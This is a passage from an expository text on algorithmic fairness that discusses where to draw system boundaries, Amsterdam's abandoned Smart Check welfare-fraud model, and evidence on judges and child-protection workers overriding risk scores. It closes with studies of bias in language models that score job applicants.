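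Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. A hiring model might penalise women for career gaps and favour them for their degrees, so that it selects men and women at the same rate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a test for this. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict the person's gender from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the features contribute differently to men's and women's scores. The auditor would still have to find out whether the difference is unfair or reflects, say, different amounts of relevant experience.

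## The boundary of the system being judged

The COMPAS dispute was about scores, but judges decide who stays in jail, and they may ignore the scores. Anyone assessing whether a court treats people fairly therefore has to choose a system boundary, the line between what an analysis includes and what it treats as outside. Selbst and colleagues wrote the best-known account in computing of what goes wrong when researchers draw this line too narrowly.

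### Three frames

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes three places to draw the system's boundary, which it calls frames. The algorithmic frame contains only the features, the labels and the rule that connects them. Within it, a researcher can ask whether the rule predicts new cases accurately but not whether it is fair, because the features and labels are taken as given. The data frame also includes the choice of features and labels, so the researcher can question the labels, or add each defendant's race and compare results, as most research on fair algorithms does. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that use the predictions. In this frame, the outcome that has to be fair is the court's final decision to release a defendant, set bail or detain.

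A guarantee about a tool's recommendations may not hold for the decisions a judge makes with them. Suppose a vendor promises that its tool will recommend release equally often for Black and white defendants, and the tool recommends it for 60 of 100 in each group. The judge follows 90% of these recommendations for white defendants and 70% for Black defendants, and detains everyone else. She releases 54 white defendants and 42 Black defendants, so the court's release rates differ by 12 percentage points even though the vendor kept its promise.

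After Kentucky made its risk tool mandatory, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool. The economist Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

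Software can also become unfair when it is combined. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that algorithms that are fair separately may be unfair together. Suppose an employer hires only people who pass two tests, and half the men and half the women pass each test. If 50 of every 100 men pass both, but only 25 of every 100 women do, the employer hires men at twice the rate. Tests that seem unfair on their own can also produce a fair result. If 60% of men and 40% of women pass one test, and 40% of men and 60% of women pass another, an employer who assigns each applicant to one test at random will pass half of each sex on average.

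### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues list five mistakes, or traps, that come from ignoring the social setting. Leaving out the judge is an example of the framing trap, in which researchers fail to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair.

The portability trap is the mistake of assuming that a tool made for one setting will suit another, when even two courts may differ too much to use the same one. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and some researchers have designed a "fair wrapper" to go around any classifier. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, object that a fairness formula needs a moral reason behind it. An employer might equalise false positive rates to promote long-run diversity, but that reason would not apply in a prison, where a false positive deprives someone of their freedom. Selbst and colleagues compare portable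 tools to light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa, which failed there partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues argue that a formula leaves out three properties of fairness.

- It is procedural. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for stealing does not, though she loses her job either way. Similarly, when a hiring test fails the four-fifths rule of thumb, American law goes on to ask whether the test is related to the job, and whether the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminates less.
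- It is contextual. Whether a distinction is wrong depends on what it means in a particular society. Sorting job applicants by surname is harmless in many places, but not where surnames reveal caste.
- It is contestable. People change what counts as discrimination through elections, lawsuits and campaigns. A programmer who writes one definition into software takes a side, usually without any public decision.

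Statutes also fix definitions, and engineers can update code, so the last point is mainly an objection to who decides.

The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a tool will change the people around it. Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976 and later added recommendations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that this let Albright separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 50%. Albright attributes this to incentives, since a visible mistake hurts a judge less if the judge was following a recommendation. The people being scored may react too. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested, and defendants who guess why may lie. Measurement can also change an institution's aims. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven purposes of punishment, including deterrence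 and rehabilitation, but a risk score used in sentencing measures only what matters to one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technological. Designers who start with a model and gradually add social detail never ask whether to build it, so Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order.

### Modelling the people too

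Selbst and colleagues recommend avoiding the framing trap through what the sociologist John Law calls heterogeneous engineering, or designing for people and machines together. A mobile phone is useless without chargers, network companies and regulators, so its designers have to know about all of them. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) gives the example of aerospace, where engineers need to understand flight deck procedures and air traffic control. Selbst and colleagues admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, so they ask for a boundary that includes at least one technical element and one social element, and a clear statement of what any guarantee covers.

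In the pretrial example, the smallest such system is the tool and the judge. A designer who knew how often the judge followed the tool could set it to recommend release for 77 Black defendants instead of 60. The judge would then release about 54 of them, the same number as for white defendants. But this would treat her bias as fixed and hide it in the software, and she might respond by trusting the tool less. Considering the tool and the judge together is more useful if it leads the court to ask why she overrides the recommendations.

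In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) try to model the social setting formally. They treat society as a complex adaptive system, whose parts keep adjusting to each other so that nobody controls or fully understands the whole. Its parts are agents, such as people and companies; precepts, the beliefs, needs and goals that guide agents; and artifacts, the things agents produce, from laws to software. The precepts include people's theories about what causes a problem. A product team usually works from its own theory without writing it down. Martin and colleagues want the team to draw the theory as a diagram, revise it with the people the product will affect, and turn it into a simulation.

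They demonstrate this with a lender. The number of borrowers, O, rises as people receive loans and falls as they repay or default. If x is the probability of repayment and y the average length of a loan in years, the number who finish repaying each year is

O × x / y.

Borrowers in group A repay with probability 0.8, and those in group B with probability 0.6. With 1,000 borrowers in each group and five-year loans, 160 people in A and 120 in B would finish repaying each year. Repayments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it, and the score then affects who gets the next loan.

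The simulation covered 20 years, and the lender changed its policy in year 10. In one version it halved the credit score it required, and in the other it gave people with low scores longer to repay. The lender's profits rose by almost the same amount in both. With the lower threshold, A's average score rose and B's fell further behind. With longer loans, both groups' scores improved, especially B's. A lender that looked only at profit would have had no reason to prefer the longer loans.

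The lower threshold did little to cause the growing gap, since the scores followed almost the same paths when the lender changed nothing. The gap came mainly from the groups' different repayment probabilities, which the model holds fixed. Martin and colleagues explain that these probabilities stand for unobserved factors such as income and education. Even this wider model therefore leaves out why group B repays less often, which is the question that matters most to anyone concerned with structural injustice.

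Their diagrams at least make such omissions visible. A cloud marks each place where people or money leave the model and stop affecting it. Borrowers who default disappear into a cloud, though in real life they may lose their homes and need help from relatives who also want loans. Martin and colleagues recommend "challenging the clouds", or asking whether anything outside the boundary does have an effect. They also warn against omitting a factor just because nobody has data on it, since that amounts to assuming its effect is zero.

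### Where to stop

A model that includes judges, borrowers and feedback is still an abstraction. In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green and Viljoen (2020) use the term "formalist incorporation" for the habit of answering every criticism of a formal method by adding another variable or metric. They quote a paper about an algorithm that families had successfully opposed, according to which the families' concerns could become "objectives within our general formulation". But if some families objected because they had no say in the decision, adding an objective would not have given them a say.

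This objection applies only partly to Martin and colleagues, who want affected people to help build the model and define the problem. Green and Viljoen also accept that formal methods have virtues and that every method has to set boundaries. They ask computer scientists to think harder about which factors they can safely ignore, but that leaves open how to identify those factors.

Martin and colleagues draw on system dynamics, a modelling tradition whose rule for where to stop is to model a problem rather than the whole system. The modellers first agree on a trend they want to change, then include whatever they need to explain it. This keeps the work manageable, but the boundary then depends on who chooses the trend, since a lender might choose profits where its customers might choose debt.

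A further test is whether including a factor could change the decision at hand. A court deciding whether to adopt a risk tool needs to know how often its judges will follow the advice, and for which defendants. It can probably ignore where the judges went to law school. If the court wants to change how judges respond to the advice, their training may matter a great deal. Simulations can help, because modellers can vary an uncertain factor and see whether the preferred policy changes.

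Widening the boundary also requires records, and institutions often don't keep them. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit of Barcelona's employment agency, divides hiring into seven stages, from the employer's advertisement to its final choice. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, so the overall result looked fair. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, and for full-time jobs 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men. An auditor with a narrower boundary could also have found these gaps by splitting the shortlisting results by salary and hours. The wider boundary mostly revealed missing records. The agency's analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records when they do, what search terms they use or why they reject someone. Without these records, it was impossible to tell how much of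 each gap came from the software, the analysts or the pool of candidates.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam drew an unusually wide boundary when it tested Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm when it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Officials wanted to show that a city could do better.

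In the existing process, a caseworker checks each application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or make a home visit. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

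Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the features. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account of how journalists audited the model with the city's help, says the model flagged every application scoring above 0.56. The training label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

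The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's criticism, the city removed age and several other features. In March 2022, the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and the algorithm was therefore disproportionate.

For its fairness measure, the city chose the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports compared this with other measures for the original model:

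| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones. Among people who had given no cause for investigation, they were wrongly flagged 1.7 times as often. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch.

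### Correcting one bias and finding another

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

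To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label "investigation-worthy". The engineers can count each Western applicant with the label as 1.25 people and each one without it as 0.83. For non-Western applicants, they count those with the label as 0.83 and those without it as 1.25. Half of each group's weighted total then has the label, so features that hint at nationality are less useful to the model for predicting it.

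In tests, reweighting almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other biases. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the difference. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. It did find the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and it reported in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

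The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that Lighthouse Reports dates to June–August 2023. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

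The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it sounds. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced screening by caseworkers, which made a direct comparison of bias impossible. According to the Algorithm Register, an employee checked the applications that the model had flagged. Those checks could show which flags were wrong, but not which applicants caseworkers would have flagged without the model.

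Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because the training data contained a far higher proportion of suspicious cases than the city would normally see. For example, if a model flags 80% of the applications worth investigating and 25% of the rest, and half of 1,000 applications are worth investigating, it makes 400 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. If only 7% are worth investigating, it makes 56 correct flags and about 230 wrong ones. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

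Part of that change may have been luck. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged many more people.

### What the pilot achieved

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thinks the project was a mistake from the start. He had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as migrant women. Amsterdam had followed nearly every recommendation for building such a system responsibly, but the result was still neither fair nor effective. The earlier tests had been falsely reassuring, and in the pilot the model wrongly flagged some real applicants who needed money.

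But the pilot served its purpose. The city had said it would judge the model on bias and effectiveness, found that it fell short on both, and ended the pilot after about 1,600 applications. Australia's government, by contrast, kept Robodebt going for more than four years. Amsterdam also disclosed enough for outsiders to check its account. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilots because tests on old data can't show how a tool will perform in use.

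The evidence reflects well on the testing but poorly on the reweighting, which removed a gap in one set of applications without preventing gaps in the next. It does not show that a fair model was impossible. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve it, and the low threshold would have been easy to fix. It is harder to say whether the extra year would have been worth the risk to applicants, especially as the Participation Council had already objected to the experiment itself.

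Stopping the model did not make the city's treatment of applicants fair either. If the system being judged is the city's whole method of choosing whom to investigate, it includes the caseworkers, and the city's analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot was also a decision to go back to the caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

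## Judging the individual case

Caseworkers like Amsterdam's can notice things that a model leaves out, such as a sick father or a lack of childcare, which is why many critics of scores expect individual attention to be fairer. That still needs checking, because the city had found its caseworkers biased too.

### Schauer's defence of generalization

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks people exaggerate the difference between judging by category and judging the individual. His book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) defends "painting with a broad brush", as Herrington (2004) reports in *Can Stereotyping and Profiling Ever Be Good Things*. According to *Generalizing Disability*, a law review article, Schauer contrasts today's suspicion of judging by category with the view of the earlier civil libertarians Tussman and tenBroek. They objected to a category only if the facts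 did not support it or the law forbade its use.

*Profiling, Good and Bad*, a Harvard Magazine article about the book, discusses disputes such as the one over laws against owning pit bulls. From 1983 to 1987, pit bulls made up about 1% of American dogs and accounted for 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. If those records are right, a pit bull was almost 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. But if the country had 50 million dogs, half a million of them were pit bulls, and those killed four people a year. A ban would then have removed about 125,000 dogs for each one that killed. The generalization that pit bulls are more dangerous is sound, but nearly all the dogs it covers killed no one.

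An owner might ask the city to test each dog instead. Schauer replies that the tester would be generalizing too. If she passes a dog because it stayed calm when a stranger took its food, she is relying on a belief about how such dogs usually behave later. A recruiter who reads about Ruth's father and decides that she will stay is likewise relying on a belief about people who return to work after nursing a relative. He has more facts than the software and may be right, but he is also predicting what Ruth will do over the next twelve months. His generalization is also harder to check than the software's, because he has not written it down.

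The argument that all judgment involves generalizing works best for predictions. Joel's Robodebt case depended on what he had earned in a particular fortnight, which a payslip could show. When an institution can find out the fact it needs at a reasonable cost, that argument is a poor excuse for using an average.

Schauer also values rules because they limit what officials can do. An official who has to follow a rule cannot waive it for a friend or for someone who reminds him of himself. But he must also follow it where it gives a bad result. Suppose a rule gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Officials with discretion depart from it in 200 cases and are right to do so in 60. They correct 60 errors and add 140, which raises the total to 180. If every error is equally bad, discretion reduces the total only when more than half of the departures are right. O'Neill's proposal to judge people's actual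 circumstances, as well as apply principles, needs officials who can meet that standard.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is hard to find out how often officials are right to depart from a rule or score, because their decisions affect which outcomes anyone can observe. No one can see whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing, or whether a rejected job applicant would have stayed for a year. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker released, hired or investigated.

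Suppose a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, and 7 of those 70 (10%) missed a hearing or were arrested again. Software would also have released 70, made up of 60 whom the judge released and 10 whom she jailed. Of the 60, 4 missed a hearing or were arrested again. The software's rate would be 4/70, or about 6%, if none of the other 10 would have done so, and 14/70, or 20%, if all of them would have. Because those 10 were jailed, the records cannot show whether the software is better or worse than the judge.

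Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can let an algorithm choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. The groups are the same size, so any difference in crime reflects how well the strict judge and the algorithm chose.

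In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and they found that an algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. These figures assume that the algorithm makes the decisions, but courts usually give its score to a judge, who may ignore it, as Kentucky's judges often did.

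### Judges who override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether such overrides improve decisions. The study covered 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

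By law, these judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so Angelova and colleagues could measure accuracy by how often either happened among released defendants. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not look worse merely for releasing more people. To estimate what would have happened if jailed defendants had been released, they again used the near-random assignment of cases. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They did this for defendants below each of several risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed. Without these estimates, they calculated, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything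 from 0% to 98%.

With it, the estimate was 90%. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

Angelova and colleagues also calculate that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of defendants who committed misconduct would have risen slightly, but the rate would have fallen because many more people would have been released. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 committed misconduct. If the judges had released all 100, about 15 would have.

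The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than the rest and did not differ noticeably in sex, race or politics. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to beat it. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its score in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

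Accuracy and racial fairness tended to go together. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm did between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble, and the more accurate judges were more likely to be in this group. So the less accurate judges were probably not sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

These findings undermine the idea that a human decision-maker is a safeguard, but the judges gave each defendant very little attention. They usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. They rarely asked a question. A judge who talked to defendants and their lawyers might do better. The outcome measure is also imperfect because it includes new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

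More information does not necessarily help people judge better, though. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, participants who got only a few facts about each defendant predicted reoffending about as well as algorithms did. When the researchers supplied more facts, the algorithms did better than the participants.

People may also interpret the same score differently for different defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with a risk estimate and some without. The estimate lowered the chance that judges would imprison an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for a poor defendant from 45.8% to 61.2%. Albright found a similar difference by race in how Kentucky's judges used risk scores.

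### Screening calls in Allegheny County

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have used their discretion better. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, county staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The first version used county records of earlier child-protection cases, crime, mental health treatment and public assistance to predict whether the child would be reported again or enter foster care.

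*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone by sending an investigator whenever the score was 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with corrected data from the county. The table shows the share of children in each group whose families were, or would have been, investigated.

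| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of many more families of both races, which could by itself widen the gap. But the ratio between the two groups would also have been higher, at 1.36 compared with 1.16. In the original data, Cheng and colleagues found less disparity in the workers' decisions than in the tool's at every threshold they set between 10 and 20.

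The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 of the staff in 2021. Several said that the tool overrated families who used public services, because those services leave records that private therapists do not. The tool also did not properly account for the allegation. In one case it gave the maximum score of 20 to the family of a child who was already in custody, so an investigation would have been useless. In another, it gave a low score to a case in which a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The worker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar report before. Some workers looked out for racial bias in who gets reported, and others said they did not consider race at all. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was not intended.

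These interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, and the county had changed the tool by then, so they suggest explanations for the smaller gap without proving them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), another study of the same tool, gives some support. A technical fault had caused the tool to show incorrect scores for some reports, and the study found that workers were less likely to follow those scores. It also found no sign that overrides were adding to racial disparities.

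It is much less clear whether the workers were more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right about 51.0% of children and the workers about 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right about 48.4% and the workers about 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. The comparison is difficult partly because of selective labels, since the county is unlikely to remove a child from a family it never investigates. The workers were also trying to find out whether a child was safe at the time, not to predict foster care within two years.

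*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines how the tool affected workers' decisions by comparing the racial gap before and after it arrived, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Reports about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, for which the tool recommends an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Differences between individual workers also shrank, as Schauer would expect from a rule.

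Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, and their before-and-after comparison assumes that the gap would have followed the same trend without it. The corrected figures in the table, which cover fewer years and count children instead of reports, show almost no change in the gap. Still, the two studies are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who had no tool. Workers with the tool may have made fairer decisions than either the tool or workers alone.

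### A randomized trial

The best evidence for combining people and scores comes from a field experiment in a large Colorado county, which Grimon and Mills (2025) describe in *Better Together?*. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned the families of 4,681 reported children to two groups. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for only one group. The score predicted whether a child would be removed to foster care, based on the family's past records but not the new allegation. Teams of about five workers read the allegation aloud, looked at the score if they had one, and discussed the case until they agreed.

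Grimon and Mills judged the teams by statewide hospital records rather than by later investigations or removals. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, because an injured child can turn up in hospital whether or not anyone has investigated the family. Access to the score cut hospital admissions involving injuries by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and a drop at least that large would arise by chance somewhat less often.

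The teams achieved this without shifting their investigations towards children with high scores, and they investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they talked more about what had changed and what the caller was now alleging. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases. A high score may also be a poor reason to investigate if someone visited the family last month, because the score predicts how much danger a child is in, while the team has to decide whether another visit would reduce it.

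The results on disparities are weaker. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, though, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink by half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how their software ran the test.

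They estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have. This comparison relies on modelling because no group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm, which would have been illegal and impractical.

### When discretion helps

The bail judges and the child-protection teams both had facts that the algorithm lacked, but these differed in quality. A caller's allegation is often the most important thing anyone knows about a child's safety. The extra facts in a bail report, such as an out-of-state address, often predicted poorly whether a defendant would return to court, and most judges gave them too much weight. Discretion seems to help when people know something important that the score omits and have reason to treat it as important.

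Working conditions probably matter too. Members of the Colorado teams had to persuade each other, and larger teams did more to reduce disparities. In Allegheny County, a supervisor reviewed each worker's recommendation. A bail judge decided alone. People would blame her if someone she released committed a violent crime, but nobody would find out if someone she jailed was harmless, so a judge who wants to avoid blame will detain too many people, however carefully she reads the file.

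The studies also judge decisions by different standards. The bail researchers could score judges against a narrow legal aim. Child-protection workers have several aims, and a tool that predicts foster care covers only some of them, so a decision that looks wrong by the tool's measure may be sensible given the worker's other aims. But an official can defend almost any decision by appealing to unmeasured aims, which is why the hospital records are so valuable.

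The extra caution that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask of loan officers is therefore most likely to help where officers can learn relevant facts and colleagues check their reasoning. A legal right to human review would do little for someone like Ruth if the reviewer saw only her four features and had only five minutes to review her case.

### Language models that read the whole file

A language model does not need a fixed list of features. If Ruth's covering letter says she left work to nurse her father, a model can read that, and it can read the letters of all 2,404 applicants. A model that read an assessor's notes might also have noticed that the person recorded as having no foot problems was an amputee.

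But somebody still decides what goes into the file. If the insurer's form has no space for a letter, the model has no more information about the gap than the old software had. Even if the letter is included, it may not affect the score. Suppose the model gives Ruth 61 out of 100 with or without the sentence about her father. If it would also give about 61 to everyone with her experience, degree, skills and gap, whatever their letters said, she is still being judged as a member of a cell, even though nobody wrote a list of features that would show this.

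Researchers use the same method to test whether models respond to things they should ignore. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied details. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models gave women higher scores than men, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

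*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that simple instructions against bias seemed to work in simple hiring tests. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the names would not have been enough, because models also inferred race from clues such as a candidate's college. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. Editing the parts of their internal calculations that corresponded to race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5%.

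Dialect can have a similar effect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgments about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death, although the prompts never mentioned race. A covering letter in her own words ought to help an applicant like Ruth explain herself, but its dialect may also lead a model to mark her down.

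Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and the effects differed in direction from study to study, so a current model may not have the same bias. To find out, an employer would have to test the model it uses with its own instructions and job advertisements. Such a test is possible because a researcher can show a model the same file a thousand times under different names, whereas a recruiter would soon notice the repetition. Angelova and colleagues needed 37,855 cases to learn how well bail judges used their discretion, and even then they could not say reliably how good any particular judge was.

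Schauer's point about generalization applies to these models too. A model that predicts Ruth will stay draws on patterns in text about other people, and those patterns are harder to inspect than a rule or a points system. An explanation it generates, such as that she had a good reason for leaving, may not describe how it reached the score. Running the application again without the sentence about her reason gives better evidence of whether that reason affected the score.

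Swapping names or dialects cannot show whether a model picks good claims handlers. The model could treat every name alike and still turn down most of the people who would have stayed. If the insurer hires only those the model recommends, it will never see how the others would have done. To find out, the insurer would have to ignore the model for a small, randomly chosen share of applicants and hire some it would otherwise have rejected.

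## Contesting, revising and refusing a classification

If a recruiter reads Ruth's letter and overrules the software, she gets an interview, but the next applicant who left work to nurse a parent will still score 0.45. Neither of them had any say in whether a gap should count against people. In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) explains why this matters by using Young's view that people are dominated when they cannot take part in setting the rules that govern their lives. On that view, people can have grounds to object to a classification even if it is accurate and does not disadvantage them.

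### When abstraction becomes flattening

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, by Rashid Mushkani, offers a test for when a classification takes away too much of this power. It calls the failure "ontological flattening", an ontology being the set of things that a system treats as real and measurable. Flattening requires four conditions:

1. The concept being classified is contested or depends on its context, as "safe" and "deserving" do.
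2. The system fixes that concept as a narrow category, proxy or target.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context drops out of the record or becomes noise.
4. The people affected have no real power to contest or revise the choice, before or after the system comes into use.

On this account, ordinary abstraction is acceptable when its scope is limited, its designers document their reasons, known alternatives and dissent are kept on record, and the people affected can appeal it or get it revised.

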